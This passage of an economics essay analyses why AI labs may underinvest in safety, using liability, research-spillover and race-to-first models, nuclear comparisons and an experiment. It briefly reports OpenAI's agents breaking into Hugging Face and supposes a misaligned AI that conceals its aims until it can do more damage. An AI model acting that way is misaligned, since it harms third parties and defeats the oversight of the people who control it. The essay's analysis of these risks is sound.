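Many people doubt that labs need the threat of court action to deter them. One commenter on Weil's summary thought the prospect of bankruptcy would deter a company like Facebook enough, even if its assets could not cover the damage. The worked model partly supports this view. In it, a $1 trillion stake justifies removing nine-tenths of a lab's hazard, but not much more, however bad the disaster would be.

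The risk that lab leaders and their families would also die in a catastrophe adds little to a lab's selfish incentive to prevent one. At $10 million per life, the lives of 5,000 employees are worth $50 billion, a small fraction of the company's value.

Concern for strangers matters much more. Suppose a lab's leaders give other people's losses just 1% of the weight they give their own. They would count an extra $1 trillion in a $100 trillion catastrophe, about as much as the whole company is worth, and an extra $800 trillion in a human extinction. Society's loss could then never be more than 100 times the loss they count, so the catastrophe term could not exceed 4.61, however large the disaster. This is a serious problem for the claim that the externality grows without limit. But concern for strangers would change the lab's decisions only if its leaders believed the danger was real and its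 shareholders let them act on it. The leaders would also count strangers' losses equally whoever caused the disaster, and losses of that kind cancel in Tan's race.

Shareholders are a weaker check than they might seem. Many own a slice of the whole economy, so a catastrophe would hurt them well beyond their AI shares. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models investors who do take account of their exposure to such a common loss. Each one nevertheless treats its probability as fixed, because a single investor's decision hardly changes it. In the simpler version of the model, which has one industry, investors can therefore build too much AI capacity. (The "market discipline" of the title has nothing to do with customers avoiding unsafe labs. It refers to changes in wages and prices that make it more rewarding for AI agents to do useful work than to divert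 computing power to tasks of their own.)

Customers could also discipline labs to some extent. A business that lost its data to a faulty AI agent would probably change suppliers, and the lab would lose that revenue long before any court ruled. But customers mostly react to failures they can see and that hurt them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The harm fell on another company, and Pinter cites the attack as an example of an externality. Customers may also leave a lab if caution leads it to hold back a model they want.

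*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, gives the most developed argument that self-interest can be enough. It models two profit-seeking firms that choose how fast to develop AI. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, which is below the firms' top speed of 1, and nobody pays for it. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits.

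For simplicity, suppose the hazard has the same value, λ, whenever the leader is ahead of safety. If both firms race instead of keeping level with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). Mutual restraint pays when λ is higher than that. Restraint against a rival that never slows down is more expensive, because the firm loses ground to it. The cost is then (1 − g)α. These two numbers divide the possibilities into three:

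- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no lasting restraint is stable.
- If λ is between the two numbers, both racing and pacing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not.

"Stable" here means that neither firm could do better by changing its plan alone, when plans depend only on the current positions of the firms and of safety. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the lower cutoff is 0.5, the upper cutoff is 1 and the hazard is equivalent to a constant 0.9. A leader that slows down while its rival races earns 0.340 for each unit of its current profit, compared with 0.345 if it keeps racing. The model's formulas imply that two level firms would each earn 0.400 if both paced. Both would be better off pacing, but neither can bring about that outcome by slowing down alone.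 *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) describes a similar pattern in a simpler model, including a "dilemma zone" where companies would earn more in total if they all developed AI safely, but they do not.

The disaster does not cancel out here as it does for Tan, because a leader that slows down makes a disaster less likely and its rival may slow down too. Firms with no legal liability can therefore restrain themselves, though only to protect their profits. This counts against the strongest versions of the liability view. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they counted any of society's losses. Because firms don't count these losses, they race at a wider range of danger levels.

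Even at high hazard, the leader races forever under the "pacing" strategy if safety has already fallen far behind, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost too much. In the middle range, pacing also becomes unstable if firms can hide their newest models for long enough before release, because a firm can then build up a lead before its rival reacts.

### Nuclear power under a liability cap

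Nuclear power is a useful comparison because the law deliberately leaves operators with only part of the risk. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what they must pay for an accident and requires them to insure up to that cap. By 2024 the cap was about $16 billion, most of which would be collected from all the country's reactor operators after a large accident. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost about ¥21.5 trillion, or roughly $190 billion. An American accident on that scale would cost about twelve times the cap.

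If uncounted losses were the main influence on safety, we might expect owners with a stronger profit motive to run more dangerous plants. The economist Catherine Hausman tested this in "Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety" (2014). From the late 1990s, as US states opened their electricity markets to competition, regulated utilities sold nearly half of the country's 103 reactors to independent power companies. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, but the new owners kept any savings and lost revenue whenever a reactor was shut down.

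Hausman compared changes in safety records at the reactors that were sold with changes at the others over the same period. This comparison removes influences that affected all reactors alike, such as new national rules. She found that safety did not get worse after the sales and improved by some measures.

The likely reason is that faults which threaten safety also tend to stop a reactor from producing electricity. An owner who wants to sell power every day has to fix them, even if the law would never make it pay for a meltdown. The result is evidence against the idea that profit-seeking and a liability cap must together produce carelessness. But the same cap applied to both groups of reactors, so comparing them doesn't test the cap's effect. Hausman's measures also covered fairly common events, which can't be used to infer the chance of a meltdown with much confidence, and government inspectors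 were watching every plant.

Weil thinks the comparison with AI fails here. Engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so regulators can require it (so strictly, in Weil's opinion, that they have almost stifled the industry). No one knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. A dangerous reactor is also often unreliable, whereas a dangerous AI system might work very well. Weil raises the possibility of a misaligned system that conceals its aims until it can do more damage. Until then, it would keep its customers happy, and its owner would lose nothing by not fixing it.

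### Finding out what a lab counts

A lab's decisions could show how much of the loss from a catastrophe it takes into account, which its market value does not. Suppose a lab accepts a delay that loses it $500 million in revenue so that it can run an extra test, and believes the test lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. If safety is the only reason for the delay, the lab is acting as if a catastrophe would cost it at least $5 trillion. That is more than the company is worth, so it must be counting some of other people's losses. If it refused to give up $50 million for the same test, it would be acting as if its loss were less than $500 billion. A series of such decisions would narrow the range, provided the lab recorded its estimate of the risk before each one. Otherwise, a low estimate could be mistaken for indifference to other people's losses.

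Insurance records are weak evidence of how much of its assets a lab expects to lose. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 could cause $100,000 of harm. It may sensibly refuse full cover, because seven-tenths of the premium would insure the $70,000 it could never have paid anyway. A lab with little cover might therefore expect to leave most of the harm to others. But Shavell also shows that an injurer indifferent to risk would buy no insurance at any level of assets below the possible harm.

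A change in the law would provide a better test. If one state made labs strictly liable, researchers could compare labs covered by the new rule with labs that were not, much as Hausman compared reactors. If Weil is right, the covered labs would spend more on precautions and research, and the effect would be weakest at developers with too few assets to pay damages. If testing increased but research barely increased, uncounted costs would be a poor explanation for the remaining shortfall in research.

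## The view that uncaptured knowledge is a failure of its own

A lab that had to pay for every harm it caused would have good reason to test its models carefully. It could still turn down research that mostly saves its rivals money, like the $150 million training method described at the start, because nobody would pay it for preventing harm elsewhere.

The research may not happen even when a lab would profit from doing it alone. Suppose a method costs $200 million to develop and would save each of five labs $300 million in expected damages. Any of them would develop it if nobody else were going to, but each would rather let another lab pay. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in "Volunteer's Dilemma" (1985). If the labs decide at the same time, without consulting each other, and all reason alike, each develops the method with a probability of just under 10%, which leaves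 a 60% chance that none does. In practice, a lab could see that nobody had started and change its mind, so the method might only be delayed. The labs would also avoid the dilemma if everyone knew which of them usually did such work.

### Fixed costs and open knowledge

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout makes the fullest version of this argument for frontier AI. Trout claims that safety research combines large spillovers with costs that a lab must pay in full before it gets any benefit. A method costs the same to invent whether a lab serves the whole market or a fifth of it, but the lab with a fifth has fewer accidents of its own to prevent.

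Trout infers large spillovers from the nature of alignment research. Economists find that intangible assets such as algorithms spill over more often than other assets, and almost all of what alignment research produces is intangible. Exploratory research also tends to spill over more than the refinement of known techniques. Much of the remaining alignment work may be exploratory, since whole branches of the field, such as the control of AI systems that nobody can trust, began with papers from the last few years.

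Trout concludes only that we should "strongly suspect" a shortage of exploratory safety research. He infers this from how research usually works, and the evidence from other industries is mixed. Farber and Martin found that firms invested more in pollution control in more concentrated industries, where each firm can spread fixed costs over a larger market, but later work contradicted them. Trout also works for a company that insures AI and favours an insurance mandate, so he has a stake in his conclusion.

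Car safety is one of Trout's more persuasive examples. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safer technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. An insurer gains from anything that reduces claims, whichever company built the car, while a carmaker finds it harder to profit from improvements that its competitors can use. But one of the improvements Trout mentions, headlights that do not dazzle oncoming drivers, involves both failures. A carmaker might neglect better headlights because competitors would copy them, or because they mostly protect drivers of other cars.

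Blomquist and colleagues make a related point in their work on global public goods. The inputs to safety research are scarce because a chip or researcher used by one lab is not available to another, but many labs can use the same knowledge. A company may keep an advance in interpretability to itself for a time, but Blomquist and colleagues expect it to influence the whole field eventually, partly because AI researchers traditionally post their papers and code openly. A lab would therefore pay full price for the inputs and later lose exclusive use of the result.

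Some public goods get funded anyway, because some beneficiaries gain enough to provide them whatever others do. Blomquist and colleagues call these beneficiaries a "privileged group", a term they borrow from the economist Mancur Olson. They have powerful states in mind, but a very large lab might fund safety research for the same reason. In the worked model, the four large labs provide safety research for the fifth, which has a smaller stake. They still stop when further research is no longer worth it for their own protection, however much the rest of the industry would gain. Blomquist and colleagues set out questions for future research and do not estimate how much safety research goes undone.

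### Weaker incentives but cheaper knowledge

If labs neglect research because rivals copy it, better secrecy is usually not the answer, for reasons Michael Spence explained in "Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance" (1984).

In Spence's model, firms do research to lower their production costs, and knowledge spreads among them as it does in the worked model. A higher spillover rate gives each firm less reason to spend on research, because it can rely on other firms' research and its own research makes its competitors stronger. But a higher rate also means the industry needs less research to reach any given level of knowledge. In the worked model, a spillover rate of one half cuts the cost of the same knowledge from $11.5 billion to $3.8 billion per lab.

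Secrecy would restore the incentive but make five teams solve the same problem separately. Spence found that an industry could do better with high spillovers if a subsidy replaced the lost incentive. On the spillover view of alignment, then, the problem is that nobody pays labs for the benefit of what they publish, not that they publish too much.

### When two firms would do more research together

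In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988) asked whether competitors would do more research if they decided on it jointly. If they would, separate decisions leave some worthwhile research undone. In their model, the answer depends on whether the spillover rate is above or below one half.

Two firms sell the same product. They first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. Each unit of a firm's research lowers its own cost per item by $1 and its rival's by $β. Once both have done their research, a firm's output is

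q = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x + (2β − 1)y] / 3b,

where x is the firm's own research and y its rival's. The highest price any customer would pay is a, the cost per item before any research is A, and b is how fast the price falls as the firms sell more.

The threshold of one half comes from the term 2β − 1. When a firm's own cost falls by a dollar, its output rises by 2/(3b). When its rival's cost falls by a dollar, the rival expands and the firm's output falls by 1/(3b). A unit of the rival's research lowers the rival's cost by a dollar and the firm's own cost by β dollars, so the firm's output changes by (2β − 1)/(3b). More research by the rival therefore leaves the firm worse off if β is below one half and better off if it is above.

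A firm deciding alone counts only its research's effect on its own output, which is 2 − β. Firms deciding together also count the effect on the partner, 2β − 1, for a total of 1 + β. This total is larger than 2 − β whenever β is above one half.

The table applies their formulas to a made-up product that costs $100 to make before any research and that nobody would buy for more than $200. Its price falls by $1 for each item sold, and x units of research cost a firm 2x² dollars. The figures are units of research per firm.

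| Spillover rate (β) | Each firm decides alone | The firms decide together | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.9 | 6.6 | 16.2 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 26.1 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 43.3 |

The column for firms that decide alone also illustrates Spence's point. Their research falls by 42% between the top row and the bottom row, yet each firm's cost per item is $13.10 lower in both rows, because at the higher rate each firm gains enough from the other's research to make up the difference. Society's target, however, is much further away in the bottom row. Even joint research falls well short of it, since the firms leave out most of what buyers gain from lower prices.

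For alignment, the threshold of one half is probably too high. It exists only because, in this model, research that spills over to a rival makes it a tougher competitor. A method that only prevents catastrophes would not help a rival cut its prices or win customers, so a firm would lose nothing if its rival learned it. Labs deciding together would then do more research than labs deciding alone at any spillover rate above zero. In the worked model under own-accident loss, a joint decision would raise each lab's spending from $3.8 billion to $5.7 billion. If customers prefer the safer product, learning the method would help a rival compete to some extent, and the threshold would lie between zero and one half.

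The spillover rate for alignment research is unknown. In a correction to their paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) suggest that general research, done before anyone has a product in mind, spills over more than applied development. If so, a finding about how neural networks represent their goals would spill over more than a filter that a lab builds around one of its own products. They also report that Suzumura had extended their main result to a wide class of models with more than two firms.

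### Measured gaps between private and social returns

Economists have measured spillovers for research in general. The main difficulty is that one firm's research helps other firms by giving them ideas but hurts them by taking their customers. A study that measured only the net effect could find nothing even if both effects were large.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated knowledge spillovers from sales lost to competitors by measuring the extent to which firms held patents in the same fields and, separately, sold the same kinds of product. A phone maker and a manufacturer of medical scanners may both patent image-processing methods without competing for customers. If the phone maker does more research, the scanner company may gain ideas but has no sales to lose. A competing phone company could lose sales even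 if it learned nothing. Ideas from others with similar patents should make a firm more productive and more valuable, while research by a competitor should lower the firm's value without making it less productive.

Another problem is that firms in the same field may all do well, and all spend more on research, because the field has become promising. Bloom and colleagues, whose working paper followed US firms from 1980 to 2001, addressed this by using changes in federal and state tax incentives. A tax break gives a company a reason to do more research even if its field is no more promising than before. If firms working on similar technologies then do better, spillovers are a likely explanation.

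They found that the gain from shared ideas was much larger than the loss from competition. The return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that paid. The firm's return already includes sales taken from competitors, which benefit the firm but not society.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen's *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* extended the data to 2015. It found that spillovers were about as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s, but that the ratio of social to private returns had risen from 3 to 4. A later version, *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, also estimates the ratio at about 4. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) reports social returns well above private ones, mainly because of spillovers. That review covers 32 papers submitted by members of the organisation's own network, so it is weaker support than a systematic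 literature search.

In the worked model, a ratio of two would add 0.69 to the gap, the assumed multiplier of three adds 1.10, and a ratio of four would add 1.39, all far less than the 4.61 that the catastrophe externality adds. Measured spillovers are therefore large enough to justify public support for research in general, but they are not evidence that the spillover in alignment is close to the externality for a $100 trillion disaster.

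These ratios are averages for commercial research before frontier labs existed in their present form, and alignment could differ in either direction. Bloom and colleagues found that small firms' research benefits society less because they tend to work in technological niches. The leading AI labs all build on nearly the same technology, so their research may spill over more. On the other hand, the firms in these studies could make money from what they learned, while a lab that expects to lose little in a catastrophe would gain little from a method of preventing one, even if the method were free.

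Patents are also a poor guide to this field. Researchers can count published patents, but alignment findings mostly appear as papers, blog posts and code, if labs release them at all. The benefits are also harder to measure than those of a new production method, which show up in a company's sales within a few years. A lower chance of a rare disaster may never show up in anyone's accounts.

### Methods that other labs adopted

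Individual methods are easier to trace. The best-known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the lab trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", in 2017. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and Anthropic and Meta used it to train their assistants. Trout notes that RLHF and its descendants are still central to the leading systems.

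One of those descendants is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022. The model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of written principles, and feedback from an AI system replaces much of the feedback from people. Two years later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek cited Anthropic's paper in its technical report on the V3 model and described using the approach, with V3's own votes as the feedback. It reported that this improved the model's results in subjective evaluations.

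A more recent example is the method Anthropic published in March 2025 for tracing the steps by which a model reaches an answer. It uses cross-layer transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a model's inner workings in a form that people can read more easily. Nine months later, in December 2025, another frontier lab, Google DeepMind, included cross-layer transcoders in Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for its Gemma 3 models.

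These cases show that the spillover rate is above zero, but not how high it is. Methods that no other lab took up are harder to notice, so a list of successes makes spillovers look larger than they are. Copying a method also takes work. For example, Anthropic's paper saved DeepMind from having to come up with the idea, but DeepMind still had to train transcoders for its own models.

The cases also don't show that copying discouraged anyone. Anthropic chose to publish both of its methods, so it must have had its own reasons to share them. The spillover argument is about research that labs would have funded if they had been paid for its use elsewhere. That research can't appear in a history of published methods because nobody did it.

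### Benefits that go to customers

A lab's customers can also benefit from safety research without paying its full value. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single company that provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. The language model saves the agencies money but sometimes makes costly mistakes, such as giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. In the main analysis, the agencies bear the whole cost of these mistakes.

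The provider first decides how much safety training to do, and this training benefits every agency. It then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency can then do extra safety training that helps only itself. Finally, the agencies compete for customers.

Because of the bargaining, the provider receives only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies. If it charges a subscription and has half of the bargaining power, it gets 50 cents for each dollar they save. If the value of its training data also grows with the square root of the amount, and the agencies do some training of their own, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider collects about a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's total profit.

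In that situation the finished products are no less safe, since the agencies make up the difference, but each agency pays separately for work the provider could have done once for all of them. If the agencies do no safety training, nobody makes up for a provider that does too little, and the products are less safe.

Agencies tend to do more safety training than would maximise the industry's profit. Fewer mistakes lower an agency's costs and let it take sales from its competitors, which adds nothing to the industry's total sales. With five agencies whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), an agency gains about 2.3 times as much from cutting its own costs as the whole industry does. But once benefits to customers count too, the agencies in this example do slightly less training than would be best for society. They would do too much only if their services were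 more alike, at about 0.6 or above.

Rivalry among the agencies also lets the provider charge more for a safe model. When the agencies rely entirely on the provider's safety training, the higher price can offset the small share the provider receives. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the provider may underinvest.

The paper covers everyday errors that more training data would reduce, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. It also models only one provider, so there is no rival to copy the provider's methods. Its addition to the spillover view is that a lab may go unpaid for part of its safety work even when everyone who benefits is a paying customer. In a catastrophe, many of the victims would not be customers, and no fee could capture what prevention was worth to them.

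### Safety work that pays for itself

The main objection to the spillover view is that much alignment work makes the product better, so a lab earns its money back from customers even if rivals copy the method. RLHF, for example, made language models much more useful as assistants, and labs have spent heavily on improving it without payment from one another.

Trout accepts this for a large class of problems. Language models sometimes present invented claims as fact, which slows their adoption in areas such as finance. A company that solved this problem would gain a substantial advantage over its competitors, so every company has good reason to work on it. The same is true of most faults common enough for customers to notice.

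However, labs may not do the right amount of research even when it improves their products. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model assumes that research improves the firms' business, and the firms still do too little of it. Labs also have reason to keep useful methods from their competitors. Blomquist and colleagues see the same tension between countries, which may keep safety tools to themselves if those tools also make AI systems more capable.

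Trout replies that the benefit to the product disappears for rare disasters. Customers cannot easily tell whether a lab has reduced the chance of a catastrophe from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, so the lab gains little by doing so. A company under pressure to increase its revenue this year has even less reason to try. On this view, labs will pay for research on common faults and neglect research on rare ones.

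As evidence, Trout cites a survey of machine-learning experts by Grace and colleagues, in which 70% wanted society to give safety research more priority than it gets. The survey's description of safety research listed biased AI systems as an example for some respondents but not others. About the same share of both groups wanted more priority, but fewer chose "much more" when the description included bias. Trout takes this to mean that experts consider catastrophic risks especially neglected. That is a reasonable reading, but the survey measured opinions about priorities, and respondents could want more research without thinking that copying causes the shortage.

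Trout also points to reports that leading labs rushed their tests for dangerous abilities or finished them only after releasing a model. These reports are poor evidence for the spillover view in particular, because running a test is a precaution and gives rivals nothing to copy.

Labs' neglect of research on rare disasters is also hard to attribute to spillovers alone, because these are the disasters whose costs a lab is least likely to bear. If labs neglected research on harms that they pay for in full but that customers rarely notice, that would be clearer evidence of a separate spillover failure.

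## The view that the race for first place matters more than either

A lab may rush even if it would pay for all the harm it caused and no rival could copy its findings. Suppose two labs compete for a $100 billion market that only one can win, and each has a 50% chance. By skipping two months of tests, one lab would raise its chance to 60%, an expected gain of $10 billion. Skipping them would also add $4 billion to the damages it expects to pay, for a net gain of $6 billion. The other lab faces the same choice and skips its tests too, which brings the chances back to 50%. Each lab now expects to pay $4 billion more in damages, and the only benefit is that customers get a product two months sooner.

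In a race for first place, a lab that arrives earlier raises its own chance of commercial leadership and lowers its rivals'. The harm to its rivals is lost sales, which are distinct from a share of the damage from a catastrophe, and no lab learns anything from another. Bloom and colleagues similarly separated lost sales from shared ideas in ordinary research.

In the example, courts already make both labs pay in full for the harm they cause, and a better market for safety methods would not change their decision to skip the tests. An outsider might wrongly conclude that the labs did not care about the people they could hurt, or that each was relying on the other's safety work.

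### The price of a month's delay

Gan's November 2026 model of racing labs compares the contest with part of the catastrophe externality. It covers a "takeoff period", from when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to put into capability research throughout the period. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest to customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake.

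If there is no catastrophe, each lab ends with a business worth B, and one lab also wins a prize, Π. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is the strength of the contest. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals would win with a probability of 55% instead of one third.

Delay usually makes the takeoff safer in this model because it gives safety knowledge longer to build up. The value of a month is the amount by which cumulative hazard, the total over the whole period, would fall if all the labs took a month longer. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that value is at least

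Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs. The monthly discount rate, r, is the percentage of a payoff's value that a lab loses by receiving it a month later. The prize's share of the industry's total value, π, equals Π/(Π + NB). With three labs, r at 0.25% and π at one half, the hurdle is 8.25% a month, meaning a cut of 0.0825 in cumulative hazard. If the probability of catastrophe were 75%, a cut of that size would lower it by about two percentage points. The hurdle is the sum of:

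- discounting, r, which is 0.25%
- the hazard externality, (N − 1)r, which is 0.50%
- the contest, κ(N − 1)π, which is 7.5%

To illustrate the formula, suppose each lab's business is worth $1 trillion and the prize is worth $3 trillion, the ratio Gan assumes. Each lab then expects to end with $2 trillion if nothing goes wrong. Arriving a month earlier would raise its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, worth $50 billion, and save it $5 billion in discounting. Together these gains equal 2.75% of the $2 trillion. But a lab that delays alone gets only a third of the protection that a delay by all three would bring, so the value of a month has to be three times as high, or 8.25%, before the lab will wait.

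A rule that slowed all three labs equally would leave their chances of winning unchanged, and the labs would get the full reduction in hazard. They would lose only through discounting, so the hurdle would be 0.25%.

### Removing one force at a time

The table gives the model's results with and without each force. The 37 months in the second row follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and the other figures are Gan's own.

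| | Hurdle per month | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but each lab counts the harm to its rivals | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but each lab ignores the harm to its rivals | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

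The research shares in the lower rows are small because the model assumes each lab's compute doubles every six months. After 69 months, 0.06% of a lab's compute is more than all the compute it had at the start.

The common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first accounts for 63 of those points, or 91%. If the labs first count the harm to each other, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the reduction. The contest's share averages 65% over the two orders. The order matters because each force makes the other worse. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard from its own speed will take three times as much risk for any private gain, including a better chance at the prize.

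When the danger is lower, the hazard externality explains more of the gap on average than the contest does. Gan repeats the exercise for a takeoff with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. The contest then explains 69% of the gap if removed first, 20% if removed second and 44% on average.

Much of the common rule's benefit also depends on a very long delay. If the rule could add no more than 12 months to the takeoff, the risk would fall only to 47%. If only one lab adopted the rule's research share, its rivals would cut their own shares from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction from a rule that bound every lab. This partly supports labs that say they cannot usefully slow down alone, although here the rivals slow down too instead of exploiting their advantage.

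### An assumed race

Nobody has measured κ. Gan assumes that racing labs would put half of their compute into capability research and calculates how strong the contest must be to make them do so. Discounting and the hazard externality account for 0.75% of the required 8.25%, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest. Real labs might hurry for other reasons, such as a belief that the danger is small, and this method would count those as part of the contest too.

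The contest's estimated importance depends on the assumed danger. In the 25% case, labs are assumed to race just as hard, but a month of delay removes less hazard, so a hurdle of only about 1.7% is enough to explain the race. The contest's part of that hurdle falls from 7.5% to about 1%. A one-year lead would then multiply a lab's odds by about 1.12 instead of 2.5, although nothing about the market for AI has changed. If the full-speed probability were below about 11.8%, discounting and the hazard externality alone would push labs past the assumed research share, and the contest would not be needed to explain the race. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are 5 to 10%, but those estimates allow for slower takeoffs, and Gan reasonably expects a full-speed one to be more dangerous.

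The 75% figure, the 18 months and the three labs all come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for regulation published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group called itself "highly uncertain" about both the speed of a takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and offered these numbers "for the sake of example".

The outcome depends heavily on κ. If the contest were half as strong, labs would put 8% of their compute into capability research and the risk would be 49%. If it were twice as strong, they would put in 95%, the most the model allows, and the risk would be 81%. The contest's share of the gap varies less, except when the danger is low. When Gan varies the inputs one at a time, removing the contest first closes 69% to 96% of the gap as long as the full-speed probability of catastrophe is at least 25%. The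 share falls to 58% at a probability of 20% and to 35% at 15%.

A lead may be worth less than labs fear. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that rivals could copy, steal or independently rediscover AI capabilities, so the winner might not take everything if several developers arrived at about the same time. OpenAI released ChatGPT about four months before Anthropic released Claude, yet by November 2026 investors valued Anthropic more highly. This is only one case, and a lead could be worth more during a takeoff, when better AI would speed up a lab's own research. A lab's behaviour also depends on what its leaders believe a lead is worth.

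### Losses outside the labs

Gan's "hazard externality" covers only the harm that labs do to one another. In the worked model, most of the catastrophe externality is harm to people outside the labs, which Gan's common rule leaves out. The averages of 65% and 44% therefore compare the contest only with the harm to rival labs, and we cannot judge from them whether the contest matters more than the harm to society.

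Gan does not extend the formula to the missing losses, but this is simple to do with illustrative numbers. When each lab counts all three labs' stakes instead of just its own, its hurdle falls to a third, from 8.25% to 2.75%. If it counted a loss 100 times its own stake, as in the worked model, its hurdle would fall to a hundredth, about 0.08%. Labs would then accept more delay than the common rule requires, even with the contest at full strength.

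Removing the contest instead would cut the hurdle from 8.25% to 0.75%, a factor of 11. By this measure, the catastrophe externality is the larger problem whenever society would lose more than 11 times a lab's stake. For a lab with $1 trillion to lose, that means a catastrophe that costs society more than $11 trillion.

The average over the two orders would also change. If labs counted all of society's losses first, the risk would already be below 6% before anyone removed the contest, provided that further delay kept lowering the hazard. The contest would then explain slightly less than half of the gap on average, even at the danger level where Gan attributes 65% of the gap to it.

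This extension leaves out what people outside the labs would gain from having powerful AI sooner, such as earlier medical treatments. If those gains were large, society would want less delay. Unlike Tan's race, the extension also relies on a lab always removing its own part of the hazard when it slows down, so a larger loss gives the lab a stronger reason to wait.

### From speed to safety budgets

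Even if the race for first place is the main reason that labs move fast, it may not be the main reason that they spend little on alignment. Gan's model takes a small safety budget as given, so it cannot explain why labs spend so little. If labs in the model could choose their budgets, they would move computing power from customers to safety, because serving customers earns them nothing.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first but leaves less for safety, so competition for first place can directly reduce the safety budget. When the market is crowded enough, firms in the model race even though they would expect a loss from reaching AGI.

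The strength of this effect depends on whether speed and safety draw on the same resources. A lab that is short of chips has to take them from other work to expand its safety research. But if it could buy more chips or hire more researchers, a larger safety budget would cost money without slowing the lab down, and the race would be a weaker reason to spend less on safety. Long tests before a release always take time, so the race discourages them more than it discourages research that runs alongside other work.

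The timing of cuts to testing could therefore help identify their cause. If the race were the main problem, a lab would shorten its tests when a rival was close to releasing a similar model and lengthen them when it had a comfortable lead. A lab that simply ignored harm to strangers would have no reason to treat the two situations differently.

### Rivals that can see each other

The labs in Gan's model choose one research share and keep it for the whole takeoff period, whereas real labs can watch their competitors and change course. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would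 be very hard to reach.

Their answers fit the view that the race for first place is what keeps labs from slowing down. They fit the hazard externality nearly as well, because labs that ignored only the harm to each other would also accept more delay together than alone. The two men also gave up nothing by answering this way, since nobody was offering them such a pause.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms develop AI at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. As long as either firm continues, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Once its rival has stopped, a firm keeps going as long as another month of development would raise its future profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster in that month. For example, it would accept a 1% risk for a 2% increase in profits, but not a 3% risk.

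If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race goes no further than the point where these two percentages are equal. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and, as the only firm still racing, will have no reason to continue. At higher levels of danger, each firm prefers to stop if the other does, and Fudenberg and Koh describe the problem as "coordination, not competition".

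The contest still affects how far the firms go before they reach that point, since part of the profit from another month may come at the rival's expense. It doesn't force them to race until disaster, but they may do so anyway if they learn too slowly that a rival has stopped or don't trust each other to behave rationally. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, likewise finds that firms which can pause and resume may hold back out of self-interest. Gan's fixed research shares probably overstate the contest if labs can observe each other well, because rivals might respond when a lab began to pull ahead.

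### An experiment with money at stake

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a simple online race as competing technology companies. They recruited 471 participants, 338 of whom are in the main analysis. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

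The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Unsafe choices also earned more points within each round. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

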